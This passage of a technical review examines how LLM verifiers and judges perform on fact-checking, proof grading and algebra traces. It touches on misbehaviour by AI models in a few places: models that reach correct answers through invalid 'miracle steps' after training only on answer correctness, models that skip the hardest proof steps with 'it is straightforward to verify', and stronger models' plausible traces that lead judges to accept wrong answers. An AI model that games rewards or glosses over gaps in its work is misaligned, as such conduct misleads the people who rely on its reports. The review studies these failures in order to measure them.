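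The seven-point gap between AlignScore and the 7B model also slightly overstates the difference between them, because the two averages cover different datasets. AlignScore's 70.4 is an average over the original ten datasets. The 7B model's 77.4 also includes an eleventh, RAGTruth, which the maintainers added after the original paper, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. RAGTruth is one of the easier datasets, and it raises the average by about a point for the systems that now top the leaderboard.

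### The leaderboard in November 2026

"Decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text, held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists nimble-v4-max at 79.5 and Clef at 79.0, both with 27 billion parameters. A version of nimble-v4 with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8.

These scores show that a verifier can reach the top of this benchmark without written reasoning, but whether reasoning would improve them is unknown because nobody ran the same models with it. The variant of Rao and colleagues' 1B reasoning verifier with extra scientific and arithmetic training scored 79.2, which would put it second on the leaderboard despite its much smaller size. Unlike the MiniCheck models, however, it had trained on the benchmark's development set.

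Direct verdicts can also be lenient. Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial decision models on all 29,320 test claims. Each accepted about 89% of the supported claims, but also about 33% of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model that they tested on a sample was stricter. Its balanced accuracy of 79.6 was close to that of the decision models, so the leaderboard average doesn't show this difference in strictness.

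### Reading a score from the probabilities

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 9, and let $p_k$ be the probability of score $k$, rescaled so that the nine probabilities sum to 1. The usual practice is to take the most likely score, the mode, and ignore the rest. The alternative is the mean:

$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k.$$

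Suppose that a judge scores two answers separately, with these probabilities:

| Score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, so the mode gives a tie. The means are

$$\mu_A = 0.6 + 3.85 + 2.8 = 7.25, \qquad \mu_B = 0.5 + 2.1 + 3.85 = 6.45,$$

and answer A wins by 0.8.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which humans had picked the better one, using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

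Ties explain nearly all of the advantage when the judge scores each answer separately. On RewardBench, without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. A tie earns half a point, the same as guessing. On those tied pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, so it should add about

$$0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50) = 3.7 \text{ points} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.35 \times (0.69 - 0.50) = 6.7 \text{ points}.$$

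The measured gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points.

The mean has no such advantage for a single yes-or-no verdict, because it is simply the probability of "yes", and passing everything above 0.5 gives the same verdicts as taking the more likely word. The probability is still useful for ranking candidates, or for raising the threshold to 0.9 where a false acceptance would do serious harm. However, Tang and colleagues note that most fact-checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold make little difference.

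### How reasoning can collapse the spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi also had their judges write a short explanation before the score, and the probabilities became less spread out. When the judges scored RewardBench answers separately, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

A standard identity shows how this can happen. Let $r$ be the reasoning text that comes before the score $k$. Over all the texts that the judge might write,

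$$\operatorname{Var}(k) = \mathbb{E}_r[\operatorname{Var}(k \mid r)] + \operatorname{Var}_r(\mathbb{E}[k \mid r]).$$

The second term is the disagreement between different explanations. A judge that writes one explanation and then reads the score leaves this term out. If half of the possible explanations of an answer lead to a 6 and half to a 7, the judge looks nearly certain of whichever number its one explanation reached.

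When judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, when judges scored each answer separately, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Nearly all of the gain came from the small models. Llama's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, while GPT-4o's rose from 87.4% to 88.0%.

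Some of the small models' gain from direct verdicts may come from formatting. When the open models gave direct verdicts, the researchers wrote the start of each reply so that a score had to come next. When the models reasoned first, any output without a readable score received the lowest score. GPT-4o gave its direct verdicts without a supplied opening, and it gained almost nothing.

The experiment also tested a weak form of reasoning, in which the judges wrote one brief explanation from one prompt, with no training for the task. Averaging the probabilities over several explanations, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues did, would restore the lost term but take many times the compute. Long, trained reasoning may also help more than the loss of spread hurts. In RewardBench's "Reasoning" category, Wang, Zhang and Choi's best result was 93.6%, from GPT-4o without reasoning, while the far smaller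 Qwen3-4B scored 96.08% with its thinking mode on in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*.

Small judges also needed reasoning when they had to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without it, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so missing information alone cannot explain the drop. GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose without reasoning, from 88.6% to 90.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi therefore recommend direct comparison for large judges and direct scoring for small ones.

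### Thinking and the size of the judge

Larger judges also gained less from thinking in a test with images. In *Multi-Crit*, by Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), a judge sees an image, a question and two answers, and decides which answer is better on one criterion, such as clarity or factual accuracy. The researchers compared thinking and non-thinking judges from two model families. The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

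| Judge | Open-ended, no thinking | Open-ended, thinking | Reasoning tasks, no thinking | Reasoning tasks, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking helped both 8B judges on both kinds of task. On reasoning tasks, it made the small Qwen judge almost as good as the large Qwen judge was without thinking. Among the larger judges, thinking helped only Qwen, and only on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned to follow a criterion.

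InternVL3.5 gives the cleaner comparison because its thinking mode can be switched on or off within one model, whereas the Qwen judges are separately trained variants. The losses are too small to show that thinking harms large judges. The larger InternVL's drop of 1.6 points amounts to about seven of the 425 judgements in the reasoning part.

*Multi-Crit* prompted every judge, including the non-thinking ones, to write a detailed justification first and the verdict on the last line. It therefore measures what long thinking adds to a written justification. A large judge that gains nothing from more thinking might still lose accuracy if it wrote no justification.

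### Mathematics and unfamiliar claims

Direct verdicts do worst on long mathematical solutions. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) made a reasoning model skip its thinking when it checked solutions. This cut token use by a factor of 27 to 40, but only 39 to 56% of the errors the model reported were real. The model hadn't been trained for quick checks, so the result doesn't show how well a trained one could do. Zhong and colleagues then trained a fast mode that writes a short diagnosis. Their system runs several fast checks, accepts the result if they agree, and otherwise starts a slow one.

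Verifiers that don't write out their reasoning can also do poorly on unfamiliar material. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the 7B MiniCheck scored 50.0 on SciFact, which is chance, while their 1B model with reasoning scored 64.7. On arithmetic claims, MiniCheck scored 51.3, about the same as the 1B model. The good training examples that helped MiniCheck do well on LLM-AggreFact evidently did not prepare it for scientific abstracts. However, the two models also differ in base model and training data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap on SciFact.

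### An experiment that would decide between the views

This view depends on whether a verifier needs to write out the intermediate results of a check or can, with the right training, compute them in a single pass. MiniCheck shows how much training can achieve when the task is to match a claim to a text. But MiniCheck had better training examples than the models it beat, and Rao and colleagues' reasoning model learned from far more text than the copy that gave only verdicts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of written reasoning.

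A decisive experiment would start with one base model and one set of claims and documents, built using Tang and colleagues' method without drawing on any of the test datasets. One copy of the model would learn only verdicts, and a second would learn reasoning followed by verdicts. Reasoning examples contain many more tokens, so the second copy would use more training compute for the same number of examples. A third copy would therefore learn only verdicts, with extra examples until its compute matched the second's. Its training data could also include examples that a reasoning copy can't use, such as the roughly 6,300 pairs that Rao and colleagues dropped because GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which may well have been the hard ones.

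The researchers would record the probability each copy assigns to "supported". For the reasoning copy, they would measure this probability after one reasoning text and as an average over several, and they would also test this copy without reasoning. They would give the direct verifiers the same computation per claim as the reasoning copy, for example by using a larger model. They would count unreadable outputs separately and report accuracy with and without them.

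The test claims would come from fields absent from the training data, such as science, contracts and arithmetic, and would be sorted by how many dependent steps each check requires. If training matters most, the direct copies should match the reasoning copy even on the longest checks. If written reasoning matters most, the reasoning copy's lead should grow with the number of steps and disappear when it has to answer immediately. The copies might also tie on one-step claims but differ on longer ones. To save compute, a direct verifier could then check the one-step claims and pass the rest to a verifier that reasons.

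## Hiding, showing or cutting the reasoning under review

The comparisons so far removed or restored the verifier's own reasoning. Showing or hiding the solution trace may also matter. The trace could help a verifier, because wrong facts and arithmetic slips are easier to catch when they are written out. It could also sway the verifier, because it is the answering model's argument for its own answer.

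In the Toyota example, the model answered 1958 instead of 1957. It wrote in its trace that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, then settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted date. A verifier reading this trace could doubt the answer because of the mention of 1957, or accept it because of the confident ending.

### Ten judges with and without the trace

Tu and colleagues drew questions from four datasets: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts; HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several facts; GSM8K; and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Ten judges (six on MATH-500) saw the answers alone and then with their reasoning traces. A judge had to reply with one word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection.

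The effect is clearest on Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 questions correctly. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, its wrong acceptances rose from 38.2% of all items without the trace to 65.8% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 22.0% to 5.8%, while its wrong rejections rose from 2.2% to 10.2%. Dividing the wrong acceptances by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong, and the wrong rejections by the 23.2% that were right, gives the error rates. In per cent, for six of the ten judges:

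| Judge | FAR, answer alone | FAR, with trace | FRR, answer alone | FRR, with trace | Balanced accuracy, alone | Balanced accuracy, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 85.7 | 15.5 | 4.3 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.1 | 74.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 67.9 | 59.7 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19.3 | 57.0 | 25.0 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 8.6 | 25.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
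| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 74.2 |

Tu and colleagues classify GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak. When shown the trace, all seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers and all three strong judges accepted fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can, in some cases, use the trace as evidence.

The balanced figures support the more modest conclusion that these traces mostly made the strong judges stricter, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace, but its balanced accuracy fell by almost 7 points because it rejected 44% of the right answers. When three quarters of the answers are wrong, a judge can raise its plain accuracy by becoming stricter. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 gained in balanced accuracy, by 2.6 points,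 but on HotpotQA it lost 11 points, as the trace raised its false-rejection rate from 38% to 68%.

The weak judges' leniency doesn't come from a preference for their own work. Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge each of its answers immediately after giving it, and it accepted 61.4% of them. As an outside judge of Qwen3-8B's answers, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without.

### Traces from a stronger model

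The strong judges did accept more wrong answers after seeing traces written by a better model. GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate on Natural Questions fell by 2 points when it saw traces by Qwen3-8B, but rose by 7 points with traces by Qwen3-14B and by 6 with those by Qwen3-32B. With traces by DeepSeek-V3.1, it rose by 70 points, from 17% to 87%.

All six judges that Tu and colleagues tested on DeepSeek's traces accepted more answers on both Natural Questions and GSM8K. On Natural Questions, Claude's false-acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, and DeepSeek's own rose from 18% to 94%. Balanced accuracy for two of the best judges in the study fell to not far above chance, from 90% to 57% for Claude and from 88% to 55% for GPT-4o.

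Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test which features of the traces led the judges to accept wrong answers. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference. But that can't explain much of the change, because the judges had rejected most of the same answers when shown them without the traces. These results favour hiding the trace when using direct verdicts to check a strong model's factual answers.

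A smaller test in mathematics gave similar results. Tu and colleagues built a balanced set from MATH-500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B judge accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning traces and 59 with them. GPT-4o accepted 1 without the traces and 6 with them. Claude accepted fewer wrong answers with the traces, 38 instead of 49, but rejected 15 right answers instead of 2.

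### Irrelevant sentences in the trace

If judges used the trace only as evidence about the answer, adding irrelevant statements to it should make little difference. Tu and colleagues inserted four true statements unrelated to the question, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They used another sample of Natural Questions, on which 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right.

With the statements at the start of the trace, DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. It accepted only 5 of 500 answers, so it rejected at least 219 of the 224 correct ones. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, but only to 39.2% when the statements came at the end. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 97.2% to 92.8%, but it accepted nearly every answer, which left little room for a reaction.

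Tu and colleagues then made the statements false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days. The Qwen3-8B judge became stricter still, with its acceptance rate falling from 61.0% to 47.6%. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with four false statements at the start (23.4%) than with four true ones (18.4%). GPT-4o apparently reacted more to the interruption than to whether the inserted statements were true.

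### What direct verdicts leave open

All these judges gave direct verdicts, so they could not write out a check of the trace, a limit that Tu and colleagues acknowledge. This probably matters most in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not pass 34% of the correct GSM8K answers when they were shown without the trace, although a model of its class easily solves these grade-school problems in writing. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because a judge has to answer "uncertain" when it rates an answer as probably but not certainly right.

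A verifier that reasons could work out its own answer and compare it with the trace, which might help it resist a persuasive trace. Or it might follow the trace line by line to the same mistake. Having the same ten judges write out their reasoning would show which happens.

Better prompting is at most a partial remedy. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), prompt changes raised accuracy on factual tasks by up to 10% but did little on subjective tasks, where self-reflection sometimes lowered reasoning models' performance by 8%.

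### Errors and justification gaps

A reasoning trace can be flawed even when its answer is right. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 of the solutions (39.7%) were soundly reasoned. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound solution. A verifier that checks solutions should therefore fail about half of the 117 that a verifier checking only answers should pass.

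*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) defines two kinds of flaw in its instructions to the verifier. One is a critical error, which is a false statement or an invalid inference that breaks the argument. One of the paper's examples is concluding from $A > B$ and $C > D$ that $A - C > B - D$. With $A = 5$, $B = 4$, $C = 3$ and $D = 0$, this would mean that 2 is greater than 4.

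A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may well be true but whose argument is incomplete. Suppose someone tries to prove that $n^2 + n$ is always even by checking $n = 1$, 2 and 3 and calling the rest clear. The claim is true, because $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ and one of two consecutive numbers is even, but the proof leaves out this reason. After a gap, Huang and Yang's verifier assumes that the conclusion holds and checks the rest of the proof, whereas after a critical error it stops checking whatever depends on the bad step. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that score individual steps, also lists a missing condition or prerequisite as a separate flaw from contradictions and false statements.

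Gaps are harder to grade than errors because how much a proof must spell out depends on its reader. Huang and Yang concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since some could pass as concise argument. The solutions to word problems that judges passed in Madiraju's deletion test, despite a missing multiplication, could also be called concise. By contrast, a formal proof checker such as Lean rejects a proof if it cannot derive a missing step itself, even if the step seems obvious to a mathematician.

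### How often verifiers miss the gaps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to competition problems in which human annotators had approved every step, and removed 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the steps in the middle part. A typical solution has 13 steps, and the largest deletion removes six of them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then rated how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4.

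The judges' average ratings fell from 3.75–3.90 after the smallest deletion to 2.91–3.29 after the largest. Mittal and Arike's reference ratings, which came from GPT-4.1 given the full solution and the deleted steps, fell further, from 3.47 to 2.17. By this measure, the judges underestimated the loss. But the experiment had no human ratings to compare against, so it shows only that the judges give higher ratings than a model that is shown the deleted steps.

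The same three judges were better at detecting errors. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version and asked whether that step followed from the ones before it. The judges caught 83 to 95% of the bad steps and wrongly flagged 10 to 30% of the original ones. But when they had to search a whole solution for a faulty step, they reported one or more in 40 to 55% of the intact solutions. How strict a judge seems therefore depends a good deal on the question, as these judges readily reported errors when asked to locate one but were lenient when asked whether the reasoning was complete.

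Reward models, which score solutions for use in training, gave considerably different scores when steps were truncated or incomplete, according to *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. The paper attributes this to learned patterns of what a solution looks like, and argues that the models measure coherence more than the quality of the reasoning.

Deleting steps from good solutions may not produce the kind of gap that models leave by themselves. For Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, the flaws had to occur naturally. They collected 80 problems from recent competitions such as the IMO and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write stepwise solutions, mostly proofs. Fifty-two annotators graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average. The annotators failed 780 of the steps,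 and 29 verifiers then graded the same steps. Seven of them show the range, in per cent:

| Verifier | Wrong steps passed (FAR) | Right steps failed (FRR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 11.9 | 83.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3 | 5.5 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 2.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 7.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 1.8 | 56.2 |
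| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9 | 1.6 | 54.3 |

The weaker verifiers pass nearly everything. In two cases that Pandit and colleagues examined, Seed-OSS-36B, an open model that did relatively well on the benchmark, passed a flawed step. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only a single input. The annotators objected that equality at one point doesn't mean the coefficients match. For example, $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ are equal at $x = 1$ but are different polynomials. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out.

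Part of this leniency may come from the instructions. Pandit and colleagues told the annotators to fail unfounded leaps and proofs that leave out a case, but the verifiers' prompt mentions neither. It defines a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with the problem and the earlier steps. An unproved generalisation can be consistent with everything before it, so a verifier could pass it and still follow its instructions.

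The grading scheme can also turn one missed error into several. Any step that builds on a wrong step counts as wrong, so a verifier that misses an early gap may also pass every step that depends on it. When Pandit and colleagues graded whole solutions, counting a solution as wrong if any step was wrong, GPT-5 passed only 6% of the flawed solutions, but GPT-4.1 still passed 80%. The published results don't separate gaps from calculation errors, so we can't tell which kind of flaw verifiers miss more often.

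Verifiers did better on this task when they did more reasoning of their own. It raised gpt-oss-120B's score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, from 61 to 75. One long check raised the smaller gpt-oss-20B's score from 60 to 71, while a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks brought no meaningful gain. This fits the argument that written reasoning matters most when a check has many dependent steps.

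Filler can also hide a gap in a solution. Researchers built *FluffInjector*, a 2026 benchmark, by replacing 25 to 40% of the steps in each solution with filler such as "Let's slow down and check our negatives here". They kept the number of steps and the final answer the same, so a judge couldn't detect the gap from either. GPT-4.1 accepted 37.43% of these solutions. SmartRM, a verifier the researchers trained on this kind of material, accepted 2.68% and judged 97.27% of all items correctly, so it can't have been rejecting everything. But it may have learned to recognise filler phrases, which would not help it with a proof that omits a case without any filler.

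### Why stricter instructions help only partly

If lenient instructions explain some of the missed gaps, a verifier with stricter instructions should catch more. Huang and Yang told their verifier to pass a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. In their system, a model writes a proof, the verifier lists its flaws, and the model revises it until the proof passes five checks out of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with this procedure. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates, but their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error and sometimes reported gaps that mathematicians would not regard as gaps. False alarms do limited damage in this system because the model can spell out the step and try again.

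Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, measured what strict instructions do. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B three different prompts, including the strict one from Huang and Yang's system, and took the majority of five verdicts. One test used 204 competition proofs with human grades. The other used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, half of them ending in the right number and half in a wrong one. The results, in per cent:

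| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: right ones accepted | Number answers: precision | Number answers: right ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| For grading proofs | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Strict | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |

The strict prompt was a clear improvement on the proofs. With the general prompt, the verifier accepted more than four wrong proofs for every right one, and with the strict prompt it accepted fewer than one. On the problems with numerical answers, the strict prompt raised precision by less than 7 points, and the verifier accepted only 15.5% of the solutions with the right number. It was probably right to reject some of the others, since a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. But more than a third of the solutions it accepted with the strict prompt ended in a wrong number, so they can't have been sound.

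Training produced the same pattern when Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the verifier agree with human grades. With the prompt for grading proofs, its precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0% on the competition proofs, but only from 60.4% to 62.6% on the numerical answers, which is within the noise. They suspect that the verifier became better calibrated and learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting better at judging the mathematics.

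Proof-grading tests can reward such shortcuts. On another set of human-graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that failed every proof whose problem contained the word "triangle" and passed the rest only if they contained a line of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections.

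Another way to be strict is to judge every step separately and fail the solution if any step fails. Guo and colleagues found that this helps. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for identifying flawed solutions from 75.9 to 83.4. Mahdavi and colleagues found that it raised precision but lowered overall accuracy, because the verifier rejected too many right proofs. The two results are compatible, since Guo and colleagues scored how well a verifier finds flawed solutions, and most of theirs were flawed. False rejections add up over a long solution. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, a sound solution of ten steps passes with probability

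$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

In practice, a verifier's mistakes on different steps are probably not independent. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 marked 5.7% of correct steps as wrong but still accepted 86% of the solutions in which every step was correct.

Repeated checks show the same dependence, since a verifier evidently misses some flaws again and again. If misses were independent, a flaw that escapes one check in five would escape five checks in a row only about once in 3,000 times. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs, all with critical errors, of two very hard problems, and it accepted 7. Neither a majority vote over five verdicts nor a reference solution in the prompt fixed this.

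Newer models still leave gaps in their proofs, and more recent systems try to make those gaps easier to see. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. They noticed that models tend to write out the routine parts in detail and pass over the hardest step with phrases like "it is straightforward to verify". They asked GPT-5.5 Pro to prove two of the problems five times each, and all ten attempts left out essential steps.

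Their system therefore places demands on the proof as well as on the verifier. The model that writes the proof must mark each difficult original step and explain it in full detail. The verifier first checks the structure, including whether the proof addresses the problem as stated and covers all its parts, and then goes through the argument line by line. It looks for vague language in the marked steps and for difficult steps that the writer left unmarked. When An and colleagues dropped the marking requirement on the same two problems, the model worked out the easier half of the proof and only sketched the harder half.

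With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. That is a much better record than GPT-5's on the 48 flawed proofs, although 17 acceptances are too few to rule out a 10% error rate among accepted proofs. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

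## Rewritten solutions and slightly altered claims

Verifiers can accept incomplete proofs, but they can also reject a sound solution because it takes an unusual approach. They risk the same two kinds of error when they check a claim after someone rewords it or changes a detail.

### Valid algebra in an unusual form

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested verifiers on linear equations of the form $ax + b = cx + d$, where a program can check every step exactly. One of their equations is $4x + 7 = 2x - 5$, which they solve in two ways:

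| | Usual form | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $2x + 7 = -5$ | $8x + 14 = 4x - 10$ |
| Step 2 | $2x = -12$ | $4x = -24$ |
| Step 3 | $x = -6$ | $x = -6$ |

The usual solution subtracts $2x$ from both sides, then subtracts 7, then divides by 2. The unusual one, which is also valid, doubles both sides, subtracts $4x$ and 14 in one step, and divides by 4.

Each form also comes in two faulty versions. An incorrect trace contains one error and carries it through to a wrong answer, for example $2x = -10$ and then $x = -5$. A "tricky" trace contains such an error but still ends with the correct answer, $x = -6$, which doesn't follow from the previous step. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found traces of this second kind from a small Qwen3 model trained only on whether its answers were right.

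The unusual traces use six kinds of move. Four are always safe: adding the same term to both sides, moving terms to the right-hand side, and multiplying or dividing by a constant other than zero. The other two, multiplying by an expression that contains $x$ and squaring both sides, can introduce false solutions. Squaring the example gives $(4x+7)^2 = (2x-5)^2$, which is true for $x = -6$ and $x = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The second solution is false because it makes the two sides of the original equation $\tfrac{17}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{17}{3}$. A trace that squares both sides therefore counts as valid only if it checks both candidates in the original equation and discards the second.

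Mazdarani and Toxtli built one test set of 1,080 usual traces and another of 1,080 unusual ones, each with 360 correct, 360 incorrect and 360 tricky traces. Three open reasoning models had to say whether the final answer was right, whether every step was valid, and which step was the first to fail. The table gives the error rates for the second question, in per cent, with incorrect and tricky traces pooled as "invalid":

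| Model | Valid rejected, usual | Valid rejected, unusual | Invalid passed, usual | Invalid passed, unusual | Balanced accuracy, usual | Balanced accuracy, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 28.1 | 98.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1 | 83.9 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 88.3 | 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8 | 85.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 95.1 | 51.3 |

On unusual traces, the verdicts had almost nothing to do with validity. GPT-OSS accepted 24% of the valid traces and 28% of the invalid ones. (Its pooled figures are approximate, because the published scores by trace type don't quite match the published overall score.)

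The models also rejected invalid traces for the wrong reasons. Phi-4-Reasoning rejected 88% of the invalid unusual traces but identified the faulty step in only 22%. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity: the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as an error. Checking the final answer takes only one substitution, yet Phi-4-Reasoning confirmed the right answer in 92% of the valid usual traces and only 56% of the valid unusual ones.

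Unreadable replies counted as errors, so the false-rejection rates may include some of these replies. But they can't explain most of the effect, since Phi-4-Reasoning gave a readable, correct verdict on 88% of the invalid unusual traces.

The example leaves it unclear what the models objected to. Its unusual form adds a detour, the doubling, but it also merges two subtractions that the usual form does in separate steps. A model might reject the trace because the doubling is unfamiliar or because a line seems to be missing. Madiraju's judges passed most word-problem solutions with a deleted step, which suggests that omission alone seldom leads to rejection, but those were different models and a different task. Two more traces would separate the causes:

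- a merged step without a detour: $4x + 7 = 2x - 5$, then $2x = -12$, then $x = -6$;
- a detour without a merged step: $8x + 14 = 4x - 10$, then $4x + 14 = -10$, then $4x = -24$, then $x = -6$.

Mazdarani and Toxtli also don't break the results down by type of move, so squaring, which takes the most checking, may account for more of the errors than doubling.

### Retraining and voting

To repair the models, Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned them on 27,000 usual and unusual traces. They also tried distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Here the material was 4,000 explanations by Gemini 3 Flash, all of which agreed with the exact labels. The results on unusual traces, in per cent:

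| Model | Valid accepted | Incorrect rejected | Tricky rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, original | 24.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, distilled | 94.7 | 79.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 16.1 | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 85.6 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 57.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, original | 14.7 | 91.4 | 84.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, distilled | 93.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 |
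| Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 34.7 | 50.8 |

Distillation almost closed the gap for Phi-4-Reasoning, but it made Qwen3-14B accept nearly everything. It raised GPT-OSS's acceptance of valid traces by 70 points and lowered its rejection of tricky ones by 15. That loss is smaller than it looks, because the original model rejected most traces of every kind. After distillation, GPT-OSS named the faulty step in 38% of tricky traces, up from 24%, but it still accepted 43% of them.

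The training and test traces used the same six kinds of move, so the models may have learned to tolerate those moves without getting better at checking algebra in general. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Majority voting over seven replies often made the original models worse. It lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy at judging whether unusual traces were valid from 54% to 31%, and Phi-4-Reasoning's from 63% to 38%. Voting helps only if a single reply is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of seven independent replies is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 87% of the time, but if that probability is 0.3, the majority is right only 13% of the time. After fine-tuning, voting raised Qwen3-14B's acceptance of valid unusual traces from 57.5% to 73.3% and slightly improved its rejection of invalid ones. The fine-tuned Phi-4-Reasoning already tended to accept traces,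 and with voting it accepted every trace in both test sets.

### Altered numbers in claims

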